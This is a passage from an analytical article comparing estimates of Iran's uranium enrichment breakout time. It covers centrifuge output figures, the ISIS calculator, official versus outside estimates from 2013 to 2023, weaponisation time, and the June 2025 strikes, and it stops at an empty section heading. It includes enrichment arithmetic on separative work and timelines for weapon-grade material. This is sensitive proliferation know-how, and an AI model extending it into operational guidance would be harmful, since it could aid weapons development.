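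Part of the remaining confusion comes from units. Analysts normally state SWU in kilograms of uranium, but Iranian officials seem to use kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, which gives a number 1.47 times larger. In 2014 Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said the IR-1 had a nominal output of over 3 SWU but yielded less than 2 in practice. Heinonen and Henderson convert the 2 to 1.3 in the usual unit. Salehi gave that figure as an upper limit, but they treat it as an estimate when they conclude that a one-year breakout time might really be seven or eight months.

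The table shows what each value implies for 5,060 machines and 4,420 SWU of work, with no machines reinstalled.

| SWU per IR-1 per year | Who used it | Time for one bomb's worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | Iran, according to ISIS | 15.9 months |
| 0.79 | Wisconsin Project | 13.3 months |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | United States, according to ISIS | 11.6 to 10.5 months |
| 1.3 | Heinonen and Henderson, from Salehi's remark | 8.1 months |

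For this reason, Heinonen and Henderson wanted the agreement to limit Iran's total capacity to 5,000 SWU a year instead of limiting the number of machines.

### The newer machines

Much less data is available on the IR-2m, IR-4 and IR-6, because Iran ran few of them in full cascades before 2020. The Washington Institute puts the IR-2m and IR-4 at 3 to 5 SWU a year. Lincy and Milhollin assume 4 for both, reasoning that the machines derive from a Pakistani design with a nominal output of 5 and lose a fifth of that in operation. In its 2013 study, ISIS knew so little about the IR-2m that it ran its calculations once with 3 and once with 5. It later settled on about 3.6, using IAEA data from a cascade of 164 machines.

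A centrifuge's output can be calculated from its design, measured in a test of a single machine, or measured in a full cascade. A breakout estimate needs the cascade figure. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran's Advanced Centrifuges* (2021) explains that this figure is lower than the other two because running many machines together is inefficient. Output may fall further when machines break or when Iran makes highly enriched uranium. AI chips have a similar gap between peak and achieved speed.

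The gap between theoretical and actual output varies too much among centrifuge models for one to serve as a guide to another. The IR-1 achieves well under half of the 2.1 or 2.2 SWU that experts calculated for it on paper. If the IR-2m achieves 3.67 SWU, it reaches almost three quarters of its nominal 5.

Estimates for the IR-6 differ most. Iranian officials have claimed about 10 SWU a year per machine, which would be 6.8 if they meant kilograms of uranium hexafluoride rather than of uranium. Lincy and Milhollin infer at least 6.6 from Fordow, where in 2022 two cascades of IR-6s produced the 5 percent enriched uranium that IR-1s then enriched to 20 percent. ISIS says the value is hard to discern but thinks 5.25 is reasonable. Goldston (2026), in *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, used two separate cases in the IAEA's May 2025 report, and each gave 912 SWU a year for a cascade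 of 175 machines, or 5.2 per machine. That supports the ISIS estimate but doesn't explain how the Fordow machines produced as much as Lincy and Milhollin calculate.

| Model | ISIS, in cascades | Lincy and Milhollin | Other published values |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.75 to 1 (Washington Institute) |
| IR-2m | 3.67 | 4 | 3 to 5 (Washington Institute) |
| IR-4 | 3.3 | 4 | 3 to 5 (Washington Institute) |
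| IR-6 | 5.25 | 6.6 | 5.2 (Goldston) |

Estimates of Iran's total enrichment capacity in May 2025 vary by about half, depending on the output assumed for each machine and which machines are counted. The machines that were enriching could do about 48,000 SWU a year using ISIS's figures for output per machine, with 0.8 SWU a year for the IR-1, or about 55,000 using Lincy and Milhollin's. Including the idle machines raises those totals to 63,000 and 73,000. Lincy and Milhollin's own total is 47,000, or about 130 SWU a day, because they leave out the pilot plant.

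By any of these figures, Iran's capacity had grown at least sixfold since April 2020, when *A Technical and Policy Note on Iran’s Recent Uranium Enrichment Capacity Claims* (Albright and Burkhard, 2020) estimated it at about 7,500 SWU. It was still far below the 250,000 SWU that Iran had just announced as its goal. The IR-1s made up 40 percent of the machines enriching in May 2025 but did only about an eighth of the work.

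### Breakage and the ISIS calculator

According to the ISIS survey, IR-1s have often failed at more than 20 percent a year. If one in five fails each year and Iran replaces none, the average number running is about 10 percent below the starting number over a twelve-month breakout, but only 2 percent below it over a two-month breakout. Breakage can reduce output by more than these percentages, because operators may isolate the part of a cascade around a broken machine. Measured output already reflects losses that happened before the measurement, so an estimate should not subtract them again.

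In *Iranian Breakout Study Drastically Overestimates Time to Nuclear Weapon*, Albright and Stricker argue that an Iranian study made that mistake, among others. The study, posted on nuclearenergy.ir during the negotiations, estimated that Iran would need at least 18 months to make 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium. It used an output per machine that already included losses, then raised the work required from 6,000 to 10,000 SWU to allow for them again. Albright and Stricker corrected the assumptions one at a time.

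| Assumption | Resulting time |
|---|---|
| Iranian study: 9,000 machines, natural uranium, 10,000 SWU | 12 to 18 months |
| Count losses once, so 6,000 SWU | 6.7 to 10.5 months |
| Start from 3.5 percent uranium | 2.2 to 3.5 months |
| Use all 18,000 installed IR-1s | 1.1 to 1.8 months |
| Add some weeks to change the cascades | 2 to 3 months |

No step in the table depends on new information about Iran's programme. The first three corrections are convincing, since Iran plainly had the enriched uranium and the extra machines. The last correction, for set-up, is harder to check.

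Unlike the Iranian study, ISIS's method accounts for what a simple calculation leaves out. The separative work formula gives a minimum that only an ideal cascade would reach. Iran's cascades are far from ideal, so dividing that minimum by the centrifuges' output gives a breakout time that is too short. To estimate the error, ISIS worked for several years with centrifuge experts at the University of Virginia, who simulated Iran's cascades. Their 2013 study modeled the four steps of the Pakistani design, and shorter versions for a state that already held enriched uranium.

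Such simulations are slow to repeat. In 2019 Albright and Burkhard built a calculator that starts from the ideal formula and adjusts the result to match the simulations. It also accounts for machines that break and machines that Iran reinstalls during the breakout.

Albright and Burkhard's hypothetical secret plant shows roughly how large the adjustment is. The plant has 3,000 IR-2m machines at 3.6 SWU a year each, or 900 SWU a month in total. Starting from 3.5 percent uranium, the calculator gives 3.1 months for 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium, including two weeks of set-up. In the remaining 2.6 months, the machines would do about 2,340 SWU of work, about 1.7 times the 1,350 SWU from the ideal formula with tails at the level of natural uranium. The result for 4.5 percent uranium, 2.7 months, implies the same factor. The 2013 simulations imply factors of about 2.2 at 3 SWU per machine and 1.6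 at 5 SWU.

The adjustment also explains most of the difference between the nine months calculated above for the JCPOA limits and the 12.4 months that the calculator gives when Iran reinstalls only IR-1s. Part of the difference may come from a lower assumed output for the IR-1.

For February 2020, Albright and Burkhard estimated Iran's breakout time at 3.8 months, the midpoint of a range from 3.1 to 4.6. Most of the range comes from uncertainty about whether the main stock of uranium was enriched to nearer 3.5 or 4.5 percent. The upper end also includes two thirds of a month for set-up, while the lower end includes none. The range is not a statistical interval. Albright and Burkhard call the estimate a realistic minimum or "credible worst-case", which excludes some of the delays that Iran's programme has often suffered. ISIS described its October 2012 estimate of two to four months in similar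 terms, according to The Iran Primer's *Iran's Enrichment Pace* (2012).

### When set-up takes longer than enrichment

Published values for set-up time differ more than those for any other parameter. According to the Iranian study, changing the cascades to make weapon-grade uranium would take at least six months. Albright and Stricker answer that it would take weeks, and that Iranian officials have spoken of reconnecting cascades in about a day. They also note that Iran could avoid reconnecting them, for example by batch recycling. They decline to go into detail because the subject is sensitive, so readers must take their figure largely on trust. ISIS assumes two weeks in most of its estimates.

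How much this assumption matters depends on the uranium Iran starts with. The next table uses the work needed to make one bomb from each kind of feed, and assumes a set-up time of two weeks and Lincy and Milhollin's rate of 130 SWU a day.

| Feed | Work left | Enrichment time | Total with set-up | Share spent on set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 5,360 SWU | 41 days | 55 days | 25% |
| 3.5% | 1,500 SWU | 12 days | 26 days | 55% |
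| 20% | 291 SWU | 2.2 days | 16 days | 86% |
| 60% | 62 SWU | 0.5 days | 14.5 days | 97% |

Doubling the number of machines would shorten the total by three weeks starting from natural uranium, but by only about six hours starting from 60 percent uranium. So by 2025, the long argument over whether a machine delivers 4 or 5 SWU a year had almost no bearing on how soon Iran could make enough uranium for a first bomb. An error of one week in the set-up time would matter far more. The half day is a theoretical minimum, because no operator would spread 49 kg of uranium over every centrifuge in the country, and Lincy and Milhollin expect the real time to be longer than their formula gives.

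Capacity matters again if Iran has only a few machines. Goldston calculates that a single cascade of 175 IR-6s could turn 60 percent uranium into one bomb's worth of weapon-grade material every 25 days. After the strikes of June 2025, Iran Watch considered a hypothetical secret plant of 3,132 advanced centrifuges, built from idle machines that survived and others that Iran might have stored. Such a plant could do about 39 SWU a day and enrich enough 60 percent uranium for five weapons in about two weeks.

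That estimate explicitly leaves out the time to build the plant and install the machines. Installing the plant's 18 cascades would take nine months at two a month, the rate ISIS assumed for reinstalling stored machines. If each cascade began enriching as soon as it was installed, the material for five weapons would be ready in about three months instead of two weeks. ISIS's rate was for halls that already had piping, so a new site would probably take longer.

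## Why official and outside estimates for Iran differed

Governments and outside analysts used the same enrichment formula and mostly the same IAEA reports, yet their breakout estimates for Iran sometimes differed by a factor of two. Most of the gap came from different assumptions about which uranium Iran would enrich, which stored centrifuges it would reconnect and how large a bomb it would build. The table pairs estimates for about the same dates.

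| Date | Official estimate | ISIS estimate | Main reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2013 | 2 to 3 months | 1.0 to 1.6 months | Whether Iran uses its 20 percent uranium |
| 2015, under the JCPOA | 12 months | 6 to 7 months | Whether Iran reinstalls its IR-2m machines |
| First half of 2020 | 6 months (Israel) | 3.1 to 4.6 months | Unknown, since Israel's inputs are not public |
| 2023 | About 12 days | 12 days | No gap |

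### 2013: whether to count the 20 percent uranium

ISIS had earlier given the longer estimate in a similar dispute. In 2011 it kept to six months for the Natanz plant when Jones calculated two, using batch recycling. In *Response to ISIS Critique of NPEC Calculations*, Jones complains that ISIS called his figure unreliable without offering a calculation of its own. The dispute was about engineering, so better modelling could narrow it. By October 2012 ISIS was working with the University of Virginia's simulations and estimated two to four months. The estimate fell partly because Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 20 percent was growing, and The Iran Primer notes that the quickest figures counted material Iran had scheduled for conversion to another form.

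A year later ISIS estimated that Iran could make 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium in as little as 1.0 to 1.6 months, according to IBTimes UK's *Iran can Make Uranium for Nuclear Bomb in Just One Month*. The accepted figure for that period was two to three months, according to the Arms Control Association. ISIS's estimate assumed that Iran would use its whole stock of near-20 percent uranium, about 200 kg of hexafluoride. The Joint Plan of Action, the interim agreement of November 2013, required Iran to dilute or convert that stock. Albright and Burkhard report that ISIS then raised its estimate to between 1.9 and 2.2 months, about the low end of the official range.

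The enrichment formula gives about the same difference as the two ISIS ranges, which are 0.6 to 0.9 months apart. Making 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium takes 1,350 SWU from 3.5 percent uranium and about 260 SWU from 20 percent. At 0.9 SWU a year each, Iran's 18,000 installed IR-1 centrifuges could do about 1,350 SWU a month, so the 20 percent uranium saved about 0.8 months.

Colin Kahl, Vice President Biden's national security adviser, said in 2015 that Iran's breakout time was two to three months and would shrink to one month if Iran abandoned the interim terms, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The White House and ISIS therefore had similar estimates for Iran both with and without the 20 percent uranium.

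### 2015: how officials reached twelve months

The administration said the JCPOA would lengthen breakout time to a year, but outsiders had to infer much of the calculation. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* assumes the inputs were the agreement's limits of 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges and 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to about 3.5 percent. ISIS understood that the administration rated each IR-1 at 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year.

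Those inputs do give about a year. At 0.9 SWU per machine per year, the remaining 4,420 SWU would take 11.6 months. That figure leaves out set-up time and the inefficiency of real cascades, which would lengthen it, and all the centrifuges in storage, which could shorten it.

Analysts outside the government confirmed the figure under the government's assumptions. In his Senate testimony, *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, Albright (2015), president of the Institute for Science and International Security, gave a mean breakout time of 12 to 14 months and a minimum of 11 to 12 months for about 6,000 IR-1 centrifuges. After the change of administration, Dan Coats, President Trump's director of national intelligence, gave a similar assessment in January 2019, according to the Arms Control Association.

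The Wisconsin Project also estimated 12 months, but it assumed a smaller bomb needing about 4,000 SWU, a less productive IR-1, and no enriched stock. The smaller bomb shortened the time by about as much as the other two assumptions lengthened it. The match with Washington's estimate is therefore partly a coincidence, and is weak evidence that either set of inputs was right. The Wisconsin Project also estimated 2.9 months for the same 5,060 machines fed entirely with 3.5 percent enriched uranium, but that required more than 1,000 kg of uranium hexafluoride, and the nuclear deal allowed 300 kg.

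### Changing one input at a time

The next table starts from the 11.6-month case and changes one assumption in each row. Every figure is a theoretical minimum from the formula, so the differences between rows are more reliable than the number of months in any row.

| Change to the base case | Time for one bomb's worth |
|---|---|
| No change | 11.6 months |
| Each IR-1 does 1.0 SWU a year | 10.5 months |
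| Each IR-1 does 1.3 SWU a year | 8.1 months |
| Tails of 0.4 percent instead of 0.3 | 10.4 months |
| The bomb takes 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium instead of 27.8 kg | 10.2 months |
| The bomb takes 20 kg | 7.7 months |
| The bomb takes 13 kg | 4.1 months |
| The 1,044 IR-1s left at Fordow also enrich uranium | 9.6 months |
| Stored IR-1s return at two cascades a month | 9.0 months |
| 1,000 stored IR-2ms, at 4 SWU a year each, return at once | 6.2 months |
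| The IR-2ms return at two cascades a month, then IR-1s | 6.6 months |
| Iran recovers 32 kg of uranium at 20 percent | 8.4 months |
| Iran has enough 3.5 percent uranium for the whole bomb | 4.0 months |

The agreement left so little enrichment capacity running that reconnecting the IR-2ms would have a large effect. They made up about a thirteenth of the centrifuges in storage, but they would add 4,000 SWU a year to a capacity of 4,554.

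The last row shows how much depended on the stockpile cap. According to FPRI, American negotiators had first proposed a limit of 1,500 IR-1 centrifuges. FPRI argued in February 2015 that with several thousand running, there were only two ways to get a nominal breakout time of one year, one of which was to cut the enriched stock. A Belfer Center policy brief warned that Iran was producing around 100 kg of low-enriched hexafluoride a month and that keeping it would reduce breakout to half a year "within just a few months". But by the formula, each extra 100 kg shortens breakout by about 0.8 months, so reaching half a year would take nearly seven months of production.

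Three shorter estimates from 2015 each have a different cause, so they don't confirm one another. Heinonen's estimate of seven to eight months, in a March fact sheet from the Washington Institute, was based on terms reported in the press before the negotiators had settled them. Those terms were looser than the final limits, for which his method gives nearly ten months.

In June, Heinonen and Henderson again reached seven to eight months, this time because they assumed a high output for the IR-1. They also warned that research cascades at the Natanz pilot plant, with a potential output of 1,300 to 1,700 SWU a year, would cut the time to eight months if Iran kept them as they were. The final agreement largely removed this second concern. For the first eight years, it allowed only small tests, such as an IR-4 cascade of up to ten machines, and forbade Iran to accumulate enriched uranium from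 them, according to the limits quoted in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016).

ISIS's estimate of six to seven months depended on the stored centrifuges. It was the only one of the three estimates that both applied to the final terms and did not rely on an unusual value for the IR-1.

### Would Iran reinstall its centrifuges?

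Albright assumed that Iran would reinstall two cascades a month, beginning with its IR-2ms. He estimated a breakout time of six to seven months, or nine to ten if Iran reinstalled only IR-1s. Given the uncertainties, he did not think the drop to nine or ten months was very significant. The drop to six or seven seemed to him to contradict the administration's claim, and he asked for further study and clarification.

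Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*, whose author had worked on the American fact sheet for the 2013 interim agreement, makes the case for the official assumption. Workers have to install, balance and spin up each centrifuge, and hurrying tends to break the machines. Iran had added slightly more than 5,000 in the year to November 2012 and about 6,000 in the following year, so it could not bring back some 13,000 within a breakout of a few months. Heinonen similarly said in Business Insider's *There's another huge potential problem with the coming Iran deal* that reinstalling machines could take almost as long as installing them the first time.

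This is a good argument against a sudden return of every machine, but ISIS had not assumed one. At about 170 machines per cascade, Iran's record works out to two and a half to three cascades a month, faster than the rate ISIS used. Albright pointed out that Energy Secretary Moniz's estimate of two to three years to reinstall everything also implied two to three cascades a month or slightly more. Another government negotiating with Iran assumed no more than two a month. So the two sides roughly agreed about the pace and disagreed mainly about whether the first cascades to return would be IR-2ms.

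Albright thought so because he expected Iran to use its best machines first, and Iran had run one IR-2m cascade at the pilot plant for several years. The agreement also appeared to leave much of the feed and withdrawal equipment in place at Natanz. However, Iran had never enriched uranium in the six IR-2m cascades at its main plant. Albright listed several things he could not know, including whether Iran could start the machines as fast as it installed them.

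Some experts thought that Iran might have made as many as 3,000 IR-2m centrifuges, though inspectors had counted about 1,000 at the main plant. By the formula, the extra machines would have cut the breakout time from 6.6 months to 6.1, because at two cascades a month Iran would have installed only about 2,000 by the time it had enough material.

Officials seem to have known that their figure depended on this choice. According to Albright and Burkhard, senior Energy Department officials and a French foreign ministry official told one of them that the official estimate left out any return of the IR-2ms. This is ISIS's account of private conversations, and no official account is public. Albright and Burkhard also write that the Energy Department did allow for the return of IR-1s, while other critics believed that it allowed for no reinstallation at all.

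Albright and Burkhard's later calculations support the official estimate of a year, provided Iran doesn't reinstall its IR-2ms. Their 2019 calculator, which allows for inefficient cascades, gives 12.4 months if only IR-1s return and seven to eight if IR-2ms return as well. ISIS's figure for the return of IR-1s alone had therefore risen by two or three months since 2015, though no new fact about Iran's machines explained the increase.

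Iran's conduct since then gives a little evidence for ISIS's assumption. Soon after Iran began to exceed the limits in July 2019, it put an IR-2m cascade back into operation at the pilot plant. This shows that Iran could bring the stored machines back into use, though one cascade in a slow and public escalation doesn't show what Iran would do in a dash for a bomb.

The same dispute returned when the Biden administration tried to revive the agreement. JINSA, an American group critical of the agreement, estimated in *Iran's Short Breakout Time Under JCPOA 2.0* that breakout would take 4.8 to 6.5 months if Iran could again keep its advanced centrifuges in storage. By then Iran had many more of them. JINSA wanted Iran to ship them out or destroy them.

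However, Brookings argued in 2015 that if the stored machines were destroyed, Iran would demand the right to make replacements for IR-1s that broke. Inspectors would then have to look for secret centrifuge production alongside a large legal industry, and Brookings considered a secret plant a greater danger than the declared ones.

### How much uranium, and in what form

The lowest estimate in the 2015 debate was three months. Alan Kuperman, a political scientist at the University of Texas, published it in the *New York Times* in June. Graham Allison of Harvard and Gary Samore attacked it in Belfer Center's *The Iran Op-Ed's Fatal Flaw*, and Kuperman set out his arithmetic in a reply, Belfer Center's *Misleading Spin on Centrifuges*. He accepted that the official assumptions gave about a year, then changed them in turn:

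| Kuperman's step | Resulting time |
|---|---|
| Official assumptions | 12 months |
| The bomb needs 13 kg of weapon-grade uranium, not 27 kg | 6 months |
| Iran also uses about a sixth of its 20 percent uranium | 4 months |
| Iran gradually reinstalls centrifuges, IR-2ms first | 3 months |

The 13 kg comes from a Natural Resources Defense Council study of how much uranium a bomb-maker with "low technical capability" would need for a yield like the Hiroshima bomb's. Allison and Samore answered that an expert might manage with less than a significant quantity, but that by expert consensus a first bomb would take more. Brookings added that a government taking such a risk would want certainty. Both replies are about what Iran would choose to do, and neither shows that a 13 kg bomb would fail. But Kuperman did not allow for losses in turning gas into metal. If 20 percent is lost, as the Wisconsin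 Project assumes, a 13 kg core requires 16 kg of enriched uranium, and the base case would take 5.8 months instead of 4.1.

Kuperman's method of multiplying fractions understates his case. Halving the uranium needed for a bomb more than halves the breakout time, because the permitted stock then supplies a larger share of that uranium. The same effect probably explains why *The Iranian Nuclear Program*, an American study by Zarif (2012), estimated 4.3 months for 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium at Fordow but 1.9 months for 15 kg. With Kuperman's smaller bomb and the extra 20 percent uranium, Iran would need no natural uranium, and the formula gives 1.4 months even if Iran reinstalled no centrifuges.

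The weak point in the step from six months to four is the 20 percent uranium. Allison and Samore, citing Moniz, said that Iran would have to dilute its enriched stock or ship it abroad. Kuperman replied that Iran was refusing to do so. The final agreement, released eight days after his reply, largely settled the question. According to Albright, it required Iran to make its 20 percent oxide into fuel plates for a research reactor, sell it abroad or dilute it. He expected most of it to leave the country before sanctions ended, though he wanted Congress to insist on this for about 125 kg in scrap and waste. The step from six months to four therefore depended on Iran breaking the agreement before it had properly begun.

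Allison, Samore and Brookings also argued that inspectors would notice at once if Iran removed centrifuges from sealed storage. Kuperman replied that he had been describing an open breakout in which Iran expels the inspectors. He was right about the length of a breakout, since detection doesn't slow the centrifuges. But early detection leaves other governments more of that time to act, and may well deter Iran from trying. Both sides accepted that a dash for a single bomb would be strange, but Kuperman said he had only used the scenario President Obama had chosen.

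### After the tenth year

Estimates of Iran's breakout time in the later years of the agreement differed because part of the text was secret. In August 2015 Albright reported, from conversations with negotiators, that the time would fall to about six months by year 13. The Associated Press obtained Iran's confidential enrichment plan in July 2016, and ISIS, which had also seen it, lowered the figure to four months. The plan let Iran install 2,500 to 3,500 IR-2m or IR-4 centrifuges in years 11 to 13, depending on their measured output. This would bring capacity to about 12,500 SWU a year by the end of year 13, enough to produce the base case's 4,420 SWU in 4.2 months.

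The Arms Control Association, a supporter of the agreement, had said that the limits for years 11 to 13 would keep Iran's overall capacity the same and that breakout would stay at 12 months or more for over a decade. The first claim was inconsistent with the plan, which let capacity grow about two and a half times. Moniz had claimed only ten years, which was consistent with the plan. Albright expected a breakout time of a few days after year 15, when the limits on enrichment level and stockpile would end.

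### 2020 and 2023

Outside estimates for 2020 ranged from about two to six months. ISIS estimated 3.8 months for February, assuming that Iran would reinstall its 1,000 IR-2ms. The Arms Control Association estimated three to six months from the IAEA's June report. It attributed the wide range to uncertainty about the advanced centrifuges and about how far Iran had enriched its stock. It also cited press leaks of an Israeli threat assessment that put the time at six months.

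The shortest figure, at least 2.3 months, came from a 2020 edition of Lincy and Milhollin's timetable. They counted only the 6,104 IR-1s then running, but their estimate is still shorter than ISIS's, mostly because they assume a 20 kg bomb and apply the formula without correcting for inefficient cascades. On the Wisconsin Project's 2015 figures, those machines would take 2.4 months to produce 955 SWU.

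By 2023 Iran had uranium enriched to 60 percent, and officials and outsiders gave the same breakout estimate. Kahl, by then a senior Pentagon official, told Congress in February that Iran could make one bomb's worth in about 12 days. Bernard's *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days* reports that ISIS also estimated 12 days in September, assuming that Iran fed 40 kg of 60 percent uranium into three or four cascades of advanced centrifuges. The formula gives roughly the same time. Making 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium from that feed takes 67 SWU, which three or four such cascades would do in 7 to 14 days, depending on the centrifuge model. The 40 kg contains only 24 kg of uranium-235, so ISIS was using its usual smaller amount for a bomb, not the IAEA's significant quantity.

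A year earlier, the Institute for Science and International Security had put Iran's breakout time at zero, and Iran's stock of 60 percent uranium had not shrunk since. The estimate of zero is presumably for a cruder device made directly from 60 percent uranium, and the 12-day estimate for the time needed to reach 90 percent. Plotting both on one graph would make Iran appear to be moving further from a bomb, when only the end point had changed.

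### Which case to plan for

Official and outside breakout estimates under the JCPOA differed mainly because analysts made different predictions about what Iran would do, such as whether it would reinstall the IR-2ms or accept a smaller bomb. Inspectors can't measure those choices in advance, so analysts had to choose which prediction to use, and that depends on what the estimate is for. Technical assumptions mattered less, since ISIS and the government used similar values for the IR-1, and raising its output from 0.9 to 1.0 SWU changes the estimate by one month.

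In 2015 Albright of ISIS used the mean as the best indicator of breakout time and treated the minimum as a worst case. By 2020 he and Burkhard were presenting a realistic minimum, arguing that nobody could assign probabilities to Iran's options and that Iran might do better than analysts expected. They excluded cases that conflicted with what was known about the programme. Using a realistic minimum is sensible for a military planner, but a legislator comparing an agreement with the alternative needs the same rule applied to both, and the 2015 comparison did this only roughly. Leaving out the IR-2m centrifuges made little difference to the estimate of two to three months before the agreement, when Iran had 18,000 IR-1s installed, but it nearly doubled the estimated breakout time after the agreement.

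*Correcting the Record*, which gives ISIS's side of an earlier dispute with the physicists Scott Kemp and Alexander Glaser, says that "all estimates are scenario driven" and criticises the two for leaving out likelier scenarios, since Iran would choose its method of breakout. According to The Iran Primer's *Iran Fact File*, Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress of the James Martin Center made a similar complaint about the Iranian government's side in 2014, objecting that the study claiming an 18-month breakout time had ignored the risk of secret plants.

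The number of bombs affects the estimate even more than the choice of centrifuges. In their 2020 timetable, Lincy and Milhollin gave at least 2.3 months for one bomb and at least 3.5 years for five, using the same centrifuges. Iran already had roughly enough low-enriched uranium for the first bomb but would have had to start almost from scratch for the rest. They concluded that Iran could not make a sudden dash to an arsenal, that a dash to a single bomb would be impractical because of the risk of detection and retaliation, and that the main danger was secret sites. ISIS bases its estimates on one bomb because it thinks the steps after producing the material would be hard to detect, so others could reliably intervene only before that production is complete.

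Some analysts thought the dispute over the 12-month figure hardly mattered. Crisis Group, which studies conflict prevention, argued that the United States could launch air strikes within days, so there was "little practical difference between six, 12 or 24 months". Iran had also had a nominal breakout time of under six months for four years without building a weapon. In 2022 Responsible Statecraft's *Don't listen to Iran deal opponents' phony complaints about 'breakout'* called the figure academic as long as Iran never tried to break out, and claimed that others would know far in advance if it did.

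That argument is strong if Iran breaks out openly and governments are willing to bomb, but weaker if Iran hides the work. Heinonen thought that confirming a concealed violation could take three months, and diplomacy or sanctions would need many more to have any effect. That would leave governments nine months of a 12-month breakout, or three to four of the six to seven months ISIS estimated. Once breakout takes less time than detection, its exact length no longer matters, because Iran has the material before anyone can respond. The Bipartisan Policy Center put that point at roughly four weeks. In 2015 both Washington's estimate and its critics' were well above four weeks, but by 2023 both were below.

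## What the estimates left out, and what happened when the data stopped

Officials and critics argued for years about the inputs to Iran's breakout time, but they agreed that it measured how soon Iran's known plants could make enough material for one bomb. In a 2020 critique for the Arms Control Association, Kelsey Davenport and Julia Masterson objected that this covers only the material, assumes a single bomb, and measures a country's capacity instead of its intentions. The estimate also leaves out any plant that inspectors don't know about, which became the most serious omission after the strikes of June 2025.

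### From enriched gas to a weapon

There is no formula for weaponisation time, the time Iran would need to turn weapon-grade gas into a working bomb, and the United States publishes no estimate of it. Davenport and Masterson report that former American officials have said about a year. They also cite a leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020, which estimated that Iran would need six months to produce the material but about two years to build a bomb. Iran Watch puts the range of estimates before the 2025 strikes at a few months to two years. None of these figures comes with published workings, so outsiders cannot check them as they checked the twelve-month breakout time.

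Adding weaponisation time to breakout time can overstate the total time to a bomb. While it was still enriching, Iran could make the parts of the bomb other than its uranium core in small laboratories that would be hard to detect. Iran has also already done some relevant work. IAEA investigators found that it ran a coordinated weapons programme from 1999 to 2003, and in 2021 Iran told the agency that it had made 200 grams of uranium metal enriched to 20 percent.

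Testing also makes the total longer. Davenport and Masterson point out that nuclear states have usually tested their designs several times, especially the small, light ones that missiles need. Other countries would very probably detect an Iranian test, and without a test Iran would be relying on a single unproven device. A gun-type bomb made from uranium enriched to 60 percent would not need a test, but it would be larger and heavier.

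Weaponisation time mattered more as breakout time fell. Under the JCPOA, Iran would have needed about a year to produce the material and, by the American estimate, about another year to build the weapon. By 2023 it would have needed only 12 days to produce the material. An error of a factor of two in that estimate would have changed the total by less than two weeks, while estimates of weaponisation time differed by more than a year.

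### One bomb or five

Davenport and Masterson think Iran is highly unlikely to break out to build only one bomb. One untested weapon is a poor deterrent, and building it would expose Iran to the same sanctions and possible military action as building several. Building several takes more material and therefore more time, so others are more likely to notice. This is why Lincy and Milhollin assume Iran would build five, the number of warheads its weapons programme aimed to build before 2004.

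In 2020, Lincy and Milhollin's minimum time for five bombs was about 18 times their minimum for one, because Iran already had enough reactor-grade uranium for the first bomb but not for the others. For five bombs, Iran would have needed at least 2.5 years to make enough of that uranium and at least another year to enrich it to weapon-grade. A plant that starts from natural uranium takes five times as long to produce enough for five bombs as for one. They estimated that 3,000 IR-2m centrifuges would take 3.2 months for one bomb and 16 months for five.

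By May 2025 Iran had so much uranium enriched to 60 percent that an estimate for one bomb was also a fair guide to how soon it could have the material for a small arsenal. Under Iran Watch's assumptions, turning that uranium into fuel for one weapon takes about 112 SWU, and for five about 560. Iran's main plants could do about 130 SWU a day, so the work would take about one day for one weapon and just over four days for five. With two weeks of set-up, the totals are about 15 and 18 days.

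### Capacity and intent

Breakout estimates do not account for whether a government wants a bomb. Davenport and Masterson illustrated this with Iran's behaviour in 2019 and 2020. Breakout time fell from about a year to between three and six months, but Iran told inspectors about each step in advance and offered to reverse the steps in return for sanctions relief. The State Department reported in June 2020 that Iran was not carrying out the main activities involved in designing a weapon.

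Davenport and Masterson concluded that technical limits can delay a bomb but can't remove knowledge that Iran already has, so an agreement also needs to change what Iran gains and loses by building one. They quoted James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, who told Congress in 2012 that Iran weighed costs and benefits and that other countries could therefore influence its decision. They also warned that treating breakout as a deadline creates the impression that others must stop a state before it has enough material, and that governments may use that impression to justify a military strike. They thought a strike would only delay the programme and might persuade Iran that it needed a bomb.

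### The case for the estimate

The best defence of breakout time is that it was designed to estimate how long others have to respond, which makes some of its omissions reasonable. Davenport and Masterson accept that producing the material is arguably the hardest and most expensive step. It also takes place in large, fixed plants that inspectors can visit and aircraft can bomb. The material for one bomb takes up only about a litre and a half as metal, and once it leaves the plant a state can hide it almost anywhere. The Institute for Science and International Security argues that others can reliably act only until then. If so, the time needed for weaponisation gives them little extra time to respond.

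Davenport and Masterson reply that the later steps are easier to hide but would still leave some time to intervene. The June 2025 strikes give this some support, since Iran Watch concludes from them that Israeli intelligence had thoroughly penetrated Iran's nuclear programme. But relying on spies to find a workshop would be a large risk, particularly after a strike had given Iran a reason to look for spies.

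The defence depends on Iran using plants that others know about and on inspectors being there to notice. Iran Watch reports that American intelligence agencies have long considered secret sites the main danger. Iran built Fordow in secret, to hold about 3,000 centrifuges, and it became public only in 2009. A one-year breakout time at Natanz would give no warning of enrichment at another secret site.

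### Short breakout times, and no known dash

The Institute for Science and International Security put Iran's breakout time at zero in 2022, and American officials put it at 12 days in early 2023. It stayed at about two weeks or less until June 2025. Iran therefore had more than three years in which to dash for a bomb, and there is no public evidence that it tried, which suggests that a short breakout time is not a good predictor of a dash. The IAEA, whose inspectors still had access to all the declared sites, said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme, according to The Korea Times.

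This counts against using breakout time to predict what a state will do. It is weaker evidence that the short breakout time wasn't dangerous, since Iran may have held back because it expected to be caught and bombed. American intelligence agencies had also become less sure about Iran's activities. In mid-2024 they dropped their longstanding statement that Iran was not doing the work needed for a testable device, though they did not say that it had started.

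Israel and the United States attacked in June 2025, arguing that Iran was getting too close to being able to produce a weapon. Davenport and Masterson had warned about this use of breakout time. However, Iran had been about equally close for three years, so a short breakout time cannot by itself explain the timing of the attack.

### How inspectors lost track

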